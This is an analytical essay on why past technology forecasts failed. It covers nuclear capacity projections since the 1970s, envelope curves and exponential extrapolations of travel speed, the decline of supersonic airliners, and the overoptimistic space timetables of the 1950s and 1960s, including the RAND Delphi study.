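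The world forecasts can be split in the same way. Krymm expected 8,900 GW of total electrical capacity in 2000, 37 percent of it nuclear. In 1991 three IAEA officials, Semenov, Guthrie and Tatsuta, expected 3,809 GW for 2000 in their low-growth case. This figure can stand in for the outcome, which was probably a little lower. Against it, Krymm's total was 2.3 times too high and his nuclear share four times too high. Multiplied together, these account for his 9.5-fold error. On a logarithmic scale, about two-fifths of the error came from demand and three-fifths from nuclear power's share.

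By 1980 the demand forecasts had improved more than the nuclear ones. Krymm and Charpentier's range for total capacity was 1.4 to 1.6 times too high by the same standard, while their nuclear share was still 2.1 to 2.9 times too high.

Judging whether forecasters favoured nuclear power requires looking at how they treated other fuels. A companion report, *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), gives a forecast for each source in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours). The outcomes below are rounded.

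| Source of US electricity | Forecast for 2000 (TWh) | Outcome (TWh) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 4,160 | 750 | 5.5 |
| Coal | 1,370 | 1,970 | 0.7 |
| Natural gas | 87 | 600 | 0.15 |
| Hydroelectric | 409 | 275 | 1.5 |
| Geothermal | 87 | 14 | 6 |
| Solar | 87 | 0.5 | about 170 |
| All sources | 6,200 | 3,800 | 1.6 |

Lane's forecast for gas covers only gas turbines, because he assumed utilities would phase out gas-fired steam plants by 2000. Many of his contemporaries thought gas was running out.

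Lane's forecast is the clearest example so far of the full era-technology error. He expected far too much from nuclear power and too little from coal and gas, even though total demand came in well below his forecast. Coal was well known in 1976, so his low figure for it reflects the belief that nuclear power would displace it.

The solar and geothermal rows support a different explanation, Geels and Smit's argument that young technologies attract inflated forecasts whether or not they are famous. Both technologies were far less prominent than nuclear power, yet Lane overestimated geothermal power by about as much as nuclear power, and solar power by much more. This evidence is thin because Lane simply allowed one quad of fuel for each of these small sources. His error about solar power also mattered little to his total, two-thirds of which was nuclear.

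### Why utilities built so few reactors

Analysts at the time disagreed about the causes. In its last annual review of the industry, which Davis quotes, the AEC blamed two unexpected developments in 1974. Demand for electricity fell as people responded to appeals for conservation and to higher bills, and inflation made it hard for utilities to raise money. These developments affected nuclear plants most because they cost more and took longer to build. By the end of September, American utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine.

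OTA also considered the main reason economic. It reported that the costs of building and fuelling reactors had soared along with the price of oil. It also reported that countries first responded to expensive oil by trying to maintain their consumption with new sources of energy, and later began to use less. The forecasters of 1974 had not anticipated that drop in consumption when they counted on countries turning to new sources.

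Reactor orders fell from 52 in 1974 to 9 in 1978. Krymm and Charpentier argued that economics could not explain the collapse, because large nuclear plants still produced cheaper electricity than plants burning imported oil. They blamed politics and pointed to a finished plant that its government had not allowed to operate. But their cost comparison shows only that nuclear power was a cheap way to meet new demand, and a utility whose demand has stopped growing may not need a new plant of any kind.

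Regulation is harder to separate from the other causes. The AEC attributed rising construction costs partly to changes in regulatory procedures, licensing delays and new safety and environmental standards, but also to late deliveries, scarce skilled labour, falling productivity on building sites and general inflation. Many of the same problems affected large coal plants. The AEC had cut the time to issue a construction permit to 19 months by 1974, but the whole project still took about eight years. Changes in the rules during construction may have done more damage than the wait for a permit.

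Accidents cannot explain the original slump, because orders had already collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Davis notes that American utilities never completed a reactor ordered after 1973. Accidents probably mattered more afterwards. Governments restricted reactors of the same type as Chernobyl's after the 1986 disaster, and an IAEA review ten years later also described public opposition to other types elsewhere. American utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

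France is a useful comparison because its state-owned utility cancelled none of its orders. Global Chance, a French group critical of the nuclear programme, reports that official planners in 1973 expected the country to use 750 TWh of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. According to *The International Nuclear Industry*, the high estimate published by the IAEA and the OECD in 1975 was that France would have 170 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The country had about 63 GW in 2003, so the estimate was about 2.7 times too high despite strong political support for nuclear power. Overestimated demand probably explains much of the gap, since the planners' demand forecast was about 1.7 times too high, although the two forecasts came from different bodies. France ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed, so persistence alone could not have made the forecasts of the 1970s come true.

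### Forecasts after the boom

By the late 1990s, forecasters had gone from overestimating nuclear capacity to underestimating it. In 1999 edie reported that the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, expected world capacity to begin a sustained decline by 2002. Instead, capacity rose to 372 GW in 2007. In 2000 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly wealthy countries, projected 323 GW for 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. Actual capacity in 2020 was about 390 GW.

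The US Energy Information Administration's forecasts of world nuclear capacity in 2020 began even lower, but rose from about 303 GW in its 2000 edition to 411 GW in its 2005 edition (Nuclear Engineering International, 2005). The 2000 forecast was 22 percent too low and the 2005 forecast about 5 percent too high. These errors are small beside those of the 1970s, and the low forecasts came when the industry was out of favour. This suggests that forecasters are swayed by recent experience, good or bad, and do not simply overrate a technology because it is well known.

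The IAEA's recent revisions have also followed events. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it lowered its projections three years in a row, and in 2013 it expected between 435 and 722 GW in 2030, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA foresees continued growth in nuclear capacity* reports. It began raising them again in 2021. According to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, the 2025 edition was the fifth consecutive increase and put capacity in 2050 at 561 GW in the low case and about 990 GW in the high case. Even the high case is little more than a quarter of what the agency in 1974 thought most likely for 2000. The IEA's main 2025 scenarios fall between the two cases, at 728 to 784 GW.

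In World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, an IAEA energy planner attributes the 2025 increase partly to demand from technology companies, higher forecasts of electricity use and new interest from development banks. So forecasts of electricity demand are again a reason to expect more reactors.

At the end of 2024 the world had 417 operating reactors with a capacity of 377 GW. Capacity had grown by about 0.3 percent a year since 2000. The low case requires growth of about 1.5 percent a year until 2050, and the high case requires nearly 4 percent. Another 62 reactors, with about 64 GW, were under construction, enough for roughly a third of the increase in the low case if no existing plants close.

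## Speed curves of the 1950s and 1960s, and why human travel speed stopped rising

Forecasters of nuclear capacity extended the growth of one technology, whereas forecasters of travel speed drew a single curve, called an envelope curve, across successive kinds of vehicle and extended that. They accepted that every kind of vehicle reaches a limit, but expected a faster kind to replace it each time. The approach seemed to work from the first railways until the 1960s. It then failed, because no one has broken the speed record set in 1969.

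### Building an envelope curve

Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, describes the procedure in Report 655 of AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, which published it in 1977. In outline, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Choose a function, such as transport, and a measure of performance, such as top speed.
2. Plot the best performance of each technology against time. Each one usually follows an S-curve.
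3. Put all the S-curves on one graph, with a logarithmic scale so that trains and rockets both fit.
4. Draw a smooth line that touches each S-curve in turn, and extend it.

The report's speed figure runs from 1750 to 2000. Steam-powered express trains and cars are at the bottom, followed by piston-engine aircraft, jets, and missiles with chemical rockets. The rockets take the line past satellite velocity and escape velocity, the speed an object needs to coast away from the Earth for good. Above them are a nuclear rocket, then interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft, all of which were conjecture. The United States had cancelled its nuclear rocket programme in 1973, and nobody had travelled faster than the Apollo astronauts of 1969.

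The shape of an envelope depends on how much better each successor is and how soon it arrives. Suppose each technology has a limit ten times higher than the one before. If a new one arrives every 30 years, the envelope is exponential and doubles about every nine years. But if the gaps between arrivals halve each time, from 40 years to 20 to 10 and so on, they add up to only 80 years, so the envelope reaches infinity at a finite date even though every technology on it levels off.

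### Why forecasters trusted the method

Robert Ayres, a physicist who became an economist, was one of the method's defenders. In *Turning Point*, Ayres (2006) recalled arguing that an economy has so much inertia that past trends are more likely to continue than to stop. In a 1986 report written at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, he described progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. Returns on research shrink as engineers approach a barrier, which produces the flat top of an S-curve, until a breakthrough allows further progress.

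If that is right, specialists will tend to be too pessimistic. An expert on piston engines in 1935 could have explained correctly why propeller aircraft would never go much faster than 500 mph, but would have been wrong to apply that limit to all aircraft. An envelope forecaster does not need to know what the next engine will be. *Technology Forecasting and Assessment* (1974), a handbook from Canada's Ministry of State for Science and Technology, says there is a strong case for letting non-experts do the extrapolating, because they would bring no preconceptions. As a success for trend extrapolation, it cites the size of nuclear weapons, which had shrunk steadily through several technical breakthroughs.

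The handbook also describes extrapolating a whole function as riskier than extrapolating a single technology, and advises against extending a curve past a physical limit, such as the speed of light for rockets. Hetman also expected envelope curves to level off eventually. He noted that most writers thought the method particularly suitable for forecasting technology, but he doubted how much progress they had made, because they had been using the same examples for a decade.

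A more basic problem is that people draw envelope curves after the event, so the historical part of the speed curve includes only technologies that replaced or outran an earlier one. It omits proposed successors that came to nothing, such as the nuclear-powered aircraft that Kennedy cancelled. The curve therefore makes replacement look more reliable than it was.

### Military aircraft as a leading indicator

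AGARD's report also contains two figures about aircraft. One fits an S-curve to the speed of American combat aircraft:

v = 17,400 / (1 + 140e^(−0.652x))

where v is in miles per hour and x is the number of decades since 1920. The limit of 17,400 mph is orbital velocity, which the figure labels a natural limit, since an aircraft going any faster would tend to climb away from the Earth. The formula gives 123 mph for 1920 and about 1,540 mph for 1960, close to the 1,526 mph that an American F-106 fighter reached in December 1959. For 2000 it gives about 9,900 mph.

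The SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph in 1976, still the record for a jet aircraft, and fighters have become slower. The F-35, which entered service in 2015, has a lower top speed than the F-106. Air forces found that missiles, radar and stealth mattered more than extra speed. The forecasters had chosen an S-curve and a sensible physical limit, as critics of naive extrapolation recommend, but their forecast was still 4.5 times too high.

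The other figure plots combat and transport aircraft together, and the military curve is used to predict the civilian one. If airliners reach each speed a certain number of years after combat aircraft, the speed of today's fighters indicates the speed of future airliners. Labels at Mach 2.2 and Mach 2.7 (multiples of the speed of sound) match the planned speeds of Concorde and its American rival, which lost its funding in 1971.

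Hetman warned that the delay is hard to measure, because military and civilian machines rarely reach the same performance. For supersonic flight it was about 23 years, from the F-100 fighter in 1953 to Concorde's first passengers in 1976. But airlines never adopted supersonic aircraft widely, and have had none since Concorde retired. Forecasters could not have learned from the delays of earlier decades that airlines would stop adopting military speeds.

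### The Air Force curve of 1953

The best-known speed curve appears in Stine's 1961 essay. He wrote that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959.

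This would be an impressive forecast, but independent confirmation is hard to find. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly's essay on The Technium, quotes the same story from Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*. *STINE*, an extract from that book posted by Broderick (1997), discusses Stine's essay at length. The later accounts therefore probably go back to Stine, who was writing after the event. Kelly and Stine also disagree about the purpose of the curve. Kelly says that generals needed to plan which aircraft to fund, whereas Stine wrote that the researchers wanted to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should "get moving".

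The introduction to Stine's essay partly supports the story. It says he worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former head of the Air Force office, so he had a good source. But it also says that around the time of Sputnik, Stine expected a man in orbit in 1967, six years later than it happened. Either he had not seen the curve or he did not yet believe it.

The curve must also have included more than aircraft. The official air speed records listed in The Technium rise from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. At that rate, an aircraft would have reached orbital velocity in about 2003. But an uncrewed American rocket had already reached about 8,300 km/h in 1949, and a curve that included such rockets could have reached orbital velocity in the late 1950s.

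Forecasters also had reasons other than speed curves to expect a satellite. Both superpowers were developing long-range missiles, and a rocket that can send a heavy warhead to another continent can put a small satellite into orbit. NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of the first American satellite project, explains that the United States planned its satellite as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced similar plans. A 1953 forecast would predate these commitments, so they do not account for it, but they help explain why the first satellite went up in 1957 rather than, say, 1961.

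Even if the story is entirely true, it is one success that people remembered, and nobody has collected the trend curves that other military offices drew in 1953.

### From orbital velocity to infinite speed

Stine's data started with a person running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC, followed by a horse at 30 mph in 2000 BC and ships at an improbable 40 mph in 1800. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and aeroplanes from 30 mph in 1903 to 500 mph in the late 1930s and twice the speed of sound by about 1952.

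An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic speed scale, but Stine's curve still bent upwards. It did so even when he also put time on a reversed logarithmic scale. He concluded that ordinary people expect progress to level off, that scientists expect a constant slope, and that both are too conservative.

He did not give an equation, but the simplest curve that behaves like this is a hyperbola, the shape that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population:

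v = C / (t* − t)

Here v is speed, t is the year, and C and t* are constants chosen to fit the data. Speed becomes infinite in the year t*, so anyone who chooses this type of curve assumes there is such a year before considering what engines can do.

The simple hyperbola fits Stine's data badly. If it passes through 30 mph in 1903 and the speed of sound in 1947, about 700 mph at altitude, it reaches infinity in 1949. A more flexible version raises the bottom of the fraction to a power k:

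v = C / (t* − t)^k

Two points are not enough to determine k. All the curves in this table pass through 30 mph in 1903 and 17,400 mph in 1961, the year that Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth:

| k | Date of infinite speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1961 |
| 2 | 1963 |
| 4.8 | 1982 |
| 10 | 2026 |
| Exponential growth | Never |

A value of about 4.8 gives Stine's date. It also gives 500 mph for 1938, which is about right, but roughly twice the actual speed for 1947. Choosing another value could have moved the date by decades, or removed it, without changing either endpoint.

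Stine also changed what the curve measured. Sputnik, which made the 1957 forecast correct, was uncrewed, but his forecast for 1982 was about crewed vehicles. He recognised that the curves for crewed and uncrewed vehicles were separating. He admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, but inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within twenty years, most likely within a few. This is an extreme form of the envelope argument, because the curve is the only evidence that a successor technology exists.

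It is unclear how seriously Stine meant his essay. Broderick calls it a provocation aimed at other science-fiction writers, and notes that Stine left his most extreme trends out of a 1986 sequel. Broderick's main criticism is that the speed curve links four or five unrelated histories. He also points out that athletes keep breaking records, but nobody expects someone to run a mile in a tenth of a second.

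### Eight million miles an hour

A plain exponential forecast also fails, though less dramatically. The first aeroplane flew at 30 mph in 1903, and Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph in 1969. That 826-fold increase amounts to 9.7 doublings in 66 years, or one every 6.8 years. At that rate, speed would double another 8.4 times by 2026, reaching about 8 million mph, a little over 1 percent of the speed of light.

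The 1903 starting point makes the trend look too steep, because the fastest people that year were on trains. If the curve starts instead from Stine's 128 mph train of 1905, speed doubles every 8.4 years and reaches about 2.7 million mph by 2026. That projection and the one from 1903 are both more than a hundred times too high.

The average also hides how uneven the growth was:

| Period | Speed at start and end (mph) | Years per doubling |
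|---|---|---|
| 1903–1947 | 30 to 700 | 9.7 |
| 1947–1961 | 700 to 17,400 | 3.0 |
| 1961–1969 | 17,400 to 24,791 | 16 |
| 1969–2026 | 24,791 to 24,791 | – |

Stine wrote at the end of the fastest period, when the evidence for accelerating growth was at its strongest. The slowdown began immediately.

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission and came close to the human speed record. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* reports NASA's figure of 24,664 mph, about 130 mph short. Dunn's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) reports that the crew traveled farther from Earth than anyone before them, reaching 252,756 miles.

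Other published figures differ slightly. Felton's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?* gives 24,527 mph for Artemis II and 24,816 mph for Apollo 10, and explains that NASA chose a gentler path into the atmosphere after problems with the heat shield on an earlier flight. NDTV's headline gives 48,021 km/h, or nearly 30,000 mph, which would be a new record but is probably a conversion error. The Executive Brief's *Artemis II hits Mach 39* gives a Mach number, and multiplying 39 by the speed of sound near the ground produces almost exactly NDTV's figure. Sound travels more slowly in the cold upper atmosphere, so Mach 39 there is a lower speed.

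### Why the record stopped rising

Apollo 10 and Artemis II reached almost the same speed 57 years apart because both were falling back to Earth. Any capsule that returns directly from the Moon enters the atmosphere at close to escape velocity, whatever engine sent it there, so the human speed record depends mainly on where people have been.

Going much faster requires far more fuel. A rocket's final speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its fuelled mass divided by its empty mass. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 10,000 mph. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, reaching Apollo 10's speed requires a rocket that weighs 12 times as much full as empty. Twice that speed requires a ratio of about 140, and four times the speed about 20,000. Dropping empty stages makes high ratios practical, but it does not change how steeply they rise. For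 8 million mph, the ratio has about 350 digits.

The nuclear rocket in AGARD's figure would have roughly doubled speed, since its exhaust is about twice as fast as a chemical rocket's. But reaching the exponential forecast for 2026 would take more than eight doublings.

Energy limits speed even with an ideal engine, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy required. At 8 million mph, each kilogram of spacecraft would carry as much energy as about 1,600 tonnes of TNT, and the crew would have to shed all of it to stop. Broderick calculates that bringing a 100-ton ship to 99.99 percent of the speed of light would take more than 220 million megatons. Relativity gives a figure closer to 150 million, which hardly weakens his point. Stine's energy curve would have met this demand, since it projected that each person would have the output of the Sun by 1981.

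Demand for higher speeds also fell. During the Cold War, governments badly wanted what the earlier speed increases made possible. Orbital velocity keeps a satellite up and could take a traveller to the other side of the world in about 45 minutes, and a speed a little below escape velocity is enough to take people to the Moon. Escape velocity was the last such threshold. Going faster would shorten a trip to Mars, but nobody has been ready to make one. Even a crew returning from Mars would probably enter the atmosphere at around 27,000 to 31,000 mph, at most about a quarter above the human speed record.

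Uncrewed probes have kept getting faster because they carry no passengers and do not have to come back. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024, according to Felton, after repeated flybys of Venus let it fall closer to the Sun. This is still only a twentieth of the speed the exponential forecast gives for a crewed vehicle.

Kevin Kelly's *Plateau of Progress*, on The Technium, describes a plot of top speeds that George Whitesides, then head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, presented at a conference on interstellar travel. The line had flattened, but Whitesides remarked that if tenfold gains resumed, vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060. Kelly bet against it, arguing that energy-based technologies, including transport, generally do not double at anything like the rate of information-based ones. This plausibly explains why the envelope curve across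 successive kinds of computer lasted much longer than the one across vehicles, though by itself it does not show when either should end.

### Airliners and Concorde

Most people never travel at record speeds. Hetman blames much of the confusion about technology on mixing up record performance, adoption and social effect. Forecasters who used speed curves did this constantly, plotting the speeds of prototypes and then drawing conclusions about ordinary travel.

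The table compares the record with the approximate cruising speed of a typical new airliner.

| Year | Record (mph) | Airliner (mph) | Record ÷ airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 440 | 190 (Douglas DC-3) | 2.3 |
| 1958 | 2,090 | 570 (Boeing 707) | 3.7 |
| 1970 | 24,791 | 560 (Boeing 747) | 44 |
| 2026 | 24,791 | 560 | 44 |

Airliners stopped getting faster in 1958, more than a decade before the human speed record stopped rising. Air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound, so an airliner flying slightly below it gets most of the available speed for a reasonable amount of fuel. Engineers have since used better engines mainly to save fuel.

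Concorde was the successor that the envelope method predicted, and it arrived roughly on time. According to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026), it cruised at about 1,350 mph and halved the flight time between New York and London. But it used roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and its sonic boom was so loud that many countries banned it from flying supersonically over land. Only 14 entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers. The last one flew in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000, falling demand and rising maintenance costs.

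Envelope forecasters assumed that the latest and most efficient system takes over, although their speed curves did not measure efficiency. Concorde was faster than its rivals but much less efficient, and the 747, which first flew a month before it, took over instead.

Concorde may get a smaller, slower successor. According to *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026), the American company Boom Supersonic is developing Overture, an airliner that would cruise at Mach 1.7. It would carry 60 to 80 passengers and fly from New York to London in about three and a half hours, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). Unlike Concorde, it would not use afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust and make an engine louder. Boom first ran a prototype of the engine's core on 21 November 2026, in a short test, and planned two more months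 of tests.

Boom had aimed to launch Overture by 2029. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said in October 2026 that this would not happen. The core of Overture's engine will also drive a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centres, which Boom plans to sell first. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) describes growing doubts about the aircraft as a result. Even if Overture flies as planned, it will be slower than Concorde was in 1976.

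### Did policy stop the curve?

Some people blame governments. In a 1997 online debate reproduced by Feynman (1997), in *thechnology*, Michael Lorrey argued that technology had not been the obstacle, and that commercial flight would still be on its old curve if governments had not banned supersonic flight over land and the 1973 oil embargo had not happened.

Carl Feynman replied that exponential growth usually ends because a market fills up or costs rise. American canals grew exponentially from 1790 to 1836, railways from 1830 to 1890 and paved roads from 1900 to 1950, and all three then levelled off. He also thought Lorrey had the politics backwards, since governments had tried to keep speeds rising past the point where it made sense, which produced the loss-making Concorde.

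Lorrey is right that the bans mattered. They closed most of the American domestic market, and a manufacturer that could have sold hundreds of aircraft might have brought the cost down. But the bans addressed a real problem. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by creating sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them. The Atlantic and Pacific remained open to supersonic flights, yet no private airline bought Concorde. Oil prices explain even less in the long run. By 1998 oil was about as cheap as before the embargo, adjusted for inflation, and still no manufacturer launched a supersonic airliner.

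His argument is now getting a partial test, because in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the American ban. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) notes that Boom's small demonstrator, the XB-1, has also achieved Mach cutoff, in which the atmosphere bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground. This happens at high altitude and only up to about Mach 1.3, so even under permissive rules, quiet supersonic flights over land would be much slower than Concorde.

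Policy had more influence on the speed record. Governments paid for every crewed flight to the Moon, and the United States stopped the flights in 1972. More money could have taken people to Mars and raised the record slightly, but no engine that anyone knew how to build could have produced the eight further doublings in the exponential forecast.

Feynman's reasoning was no more reliable as a general rule than the curve he criticised. In the same message he suggested that the rising cost of chip factories might keep Intel's Pentium processors at 500 MHz for decades, but Intel sold one at twice that speed in 2000.

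### Average speed kept rising

The history of travel speed looks much steadier when measured by how far ordinary people travel in a day, as in *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998). Surveys from many countries suggest that people spend about an hour a day travelling, whatever their income, and about 11 to 15 percent of their disposable income on it. When transport gets faster, people mostly travel farther instead of saving time. Distance per day is therefore a good measure of the average speed people can afford.

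By this measure, American mobility, including walking, grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1880. At that rate it would have grown about sixfold between 1903 and 1969, while the speed in the worked example rose 826-fold. Growth was steady because each new kind of transport spread slowly. Faster vehicles were usually more expensive at first, and as people's incomes rose, they shifted a few minutes of their daily hour of travel to faster ones.

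In the 1990s, Europeans travelled about 35 km a day. They flew only 2.5 km of that, which took about 15 seconds at an average of 600 km/h. Doubling the speed of every airliner would have raised the total by 7 percent in the same flying time. Spending another 15 seconds a day on ordinary airliners would have added the same distance, and cheaper tickets could have achieved that without a new aircraft.

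Ausubel and colleagues also consider "inclusive speed", which covers the whole journey from door to door. For a traveller from New York to London who spent four hours getting to, through and from airports, Concorde cut the journey from about 11 hours to seven and a half. Although it flew twice as fast, it made the whole trip only about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed again would have saved less than two more hours.

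This account explains why travel could keep changing after the speed record stopped rising, and aircraft could transform it without getting faster. Air traffic in passenger-kilometres grew about 50-fold in the half-century before the study, although airliners stopped getting faster after 1958.

But the study also extrapolated, assuming that mobility would keep growing by 2.7 percent a year and double in about 25 years. Instead, American driving per person peaked around 2004 and was still slightly lower two decades later. Because the growth of canals, railways, roads and airways had peaked at intervals of 50 to 60 years, the three researchers concluded that a new, fast form of transport should enter service around 2000. They chose magnetically levitated trains, or maglevs, which could eventually run through tunnels with little air and cover 2,500 km in 20 minutes. They also thought that aviation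 would "soon" need a jumbo jet that flew at more than five times the speed of sound.

They used a much better measure of how people travel than the speed record, but they still expected a successor to arrive on schedule. Their main evidence for maglevs was a line between Hamburg and Berlin, which they described as under construction. Germany cancelled it in 2000. Shanghai opened a 19-mile line to its airport a few years later, and it is still the only high-speed maglev in regular passenger service.

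## Space forecasts before and after Sputnik and Apollo

Forecasters in the 1960s expected people to reach Mars by the 1980s. A few years earlier, some had thought people would not reach even the Moon until about 2000. Spaceflight shows how forecasts of a technology change as it becomes prominent, in one case within a single forecaster's work.

### Late dates after Sputnik

The first forecasts after Sputnik were cautious. The planetarium director I. M. Levitt published a timetable for space travel in the New York Times Magazine in 1957, and *1957 Revisited* (2005) reproduces it. He expected a person to reach space in 1968, a crewed space station in 1978, and the first departures for the Moon, Mercury and Mars in 2000. Yuri Gagarin reached space in 1961, Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union launched a space station in 1971.

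Look magazine published a similar timetable in December 1957, according to io9's *Space Travel Predictions from Look Magazine, 1957*. The magazine predicted the first piloted satellite between 1970 and 1980, a trip around the Moon in the 1980s and a landing in the 1990s. It expected that travel to the planets would probably not happen in the lifetime of anyone then alive. Even the rocket enthusiast Willy Ley, in a timetable from the same period, expected people to orbit the Earth in 1965 and fly around the Moon in 1973. Both dates were four or five years too late.

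Levitt's reasoning helps explain the delay. *Now downright lost in archives* (2010) quotes his May 1958 Popular Science article, in which he argued that a landing required a crewed space station as a base of operations, but Apollo landed without one. His forecast for machines was more accurate. He expected instruments on the Moon by 1968, and a Soviet probe made a soft landing there in 1966.

Some scientists instead expected progress too soon. Stafford (2020), in *The Hardest to Achieve, the Easiest to Imagine*, studied space predictions in three newspapers published near NASA centres. In November 1957 one of them reported that scientists at the Smithsonian's observatory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, expected a Soviet rocket to reach the Moon within a week, but none did for almost two years.

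Levitt and Look predicted the Moon landing two or three decades too late, which suggests that a technology's prominence is not enough to inflate forecasts. Their forecasts came after Sputnik, but before the United States had launched a satellite or anyone had committed money to sending people into space.

### Closer dates in 1960 and 1961

By 1960 a forecast in *Look* magazine put the first person on the Moon between 1967 and 1969, which was right. Two government forecasts from the time were too late. NASA's long-range plan of 1959 put a landing after 1970. According to Project Syndicate's *The Dream of Space*, the plan adopted most of the steps that visionaries such as the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had described before Sputnik. In December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers reported that a landing would not be possible until after 1975 and estimated that it would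 cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of the cost of earlier flights.

Four months later, Vice President Lyndon Johnson sent President Kennedy a memorandum, reproduced in *Exploring the Unknown*, that suggested a landing in 1966 or 1967. Rockets had not advanced enough in those four months to move the date up by a decade, but Gagarin had flown, Kennedy wanted a race that the United States could win, and money was suddenly available. By 1962 NASA was aiming for the end of the decade, or 1968 with luck, according to a timetable on Real Time 1960s.

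Apollo cost about $25 billion, so Eisenhower's advisers had, if anything, overestimated the cost. They got the date wrong because they did not foresee how fast the government would spend the money. Johnson's date was closer partly because he was helping to choose it.

### The RAND panel of 1963 and 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is the best record of expert opinion near the peak of the space race. Gordon and Helmer worked with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round.

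Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom just over half worked for RAND or advised it. They divided the participants into six panels, one of them on space, and sent four questionnaires about two months apart. Panel members estimated the year by which each event had an even chance of happening. The table gives the median estimate for some of the space events.

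| Event | Median estimate | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | None |
| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | By 1984 | None |
| Crewed landing on Mars | About 1984–1990 | None |
| Making propellant on the Moon | 1990 | None |
| Commercial rocket travel between places on Earth | 2000 | None |

The range for the Mars landing is an inference. Gordon and Helmer left the landing out of their summary of the world in 1984, but listed it before lunar propellant in a chart arranged by date.

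The panel members disagreed more about distant events. The middle half of the estimates ran from 1980 to 2020 for lunar propellant and from 1985 to "never" for commercial rocket travel. They were still too confident. Gordon and Helmer also asked when an event would be 90 percent likely, and that date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date. If the panel gave a Mars landing an even chance by 1990, the 90 percent date would have been about 2011.

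The estimates for events in the next 15 years were very close, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that space specialists expected to keep. The specialists were therefore partly reporting a schedule, and further rounds could not test whether the government would continue to fund it. Norman Dalkey of RAND acknowledged a related limit in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the proceedings of a 1967 symposium. He explained that a Delphi study shows only that opinions converge when nobody can yet check the answers.

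News reports made the agreement look stronger than it was. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) reported that 82 scientists had agreed that people would establish a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and land on Mars. But 82 was the total for all six panels, each of which returned about 15 questionnaires per round.

The other panels were also too optimistic about some technologies, expecting controlled fusion power in 1986 and limited control of regional weather in 1990. The automation panel was more accurate about direct links between shops and banks for checking credit, which it expected in the mid- to late 1970s. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts overrated space more than other technologies.

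### Mars by the 1980s

Companies and engineers made similar plans. TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, asked its experts to predict when future inventions would appear in an exercise called Probe, and their 1966 list included a crewed lunar base in the late 1970s. The RAND researchers Freeman, Moore and Schilling, in *A Program of Astronomy Research on the Moon and Its Logistics Implications*, added an observatory to an existing plan for a lunar base and judged it feasible in the 1970s and 1980s. The NASA engineers Faget and Purser, in *From Mercury to Mars*, argued that Apollo and a space station would provide a sound foundation for flights to other planets.

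Levitt changed his mind too. In July 1965 he told an audience in Buffalo that Americans might land on the Moon in 1969, two years ahead of schedule, and would land on Mars by 1976. In eight years he had moved his Mars date up by 24 years. Von Braun's forecast changed even more. In 1954 he thought a Mars expedition was a century or more away, but in August 1969 he presented a plan for a landing in 1982.

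He presented it to the Space Task Group, which President Nixon had asked to recommend a programme to follow Apollo. In its September 1969 report, published by NASA, the group concluded that the agency could land people on Mars within 15 years. Its faster options also included a lunar base in about 1980. These dates were partly proposals, because the group was describing what NASA could do if the government chose to pay. The most ambitious option would have roughly doubled the agency's budget.

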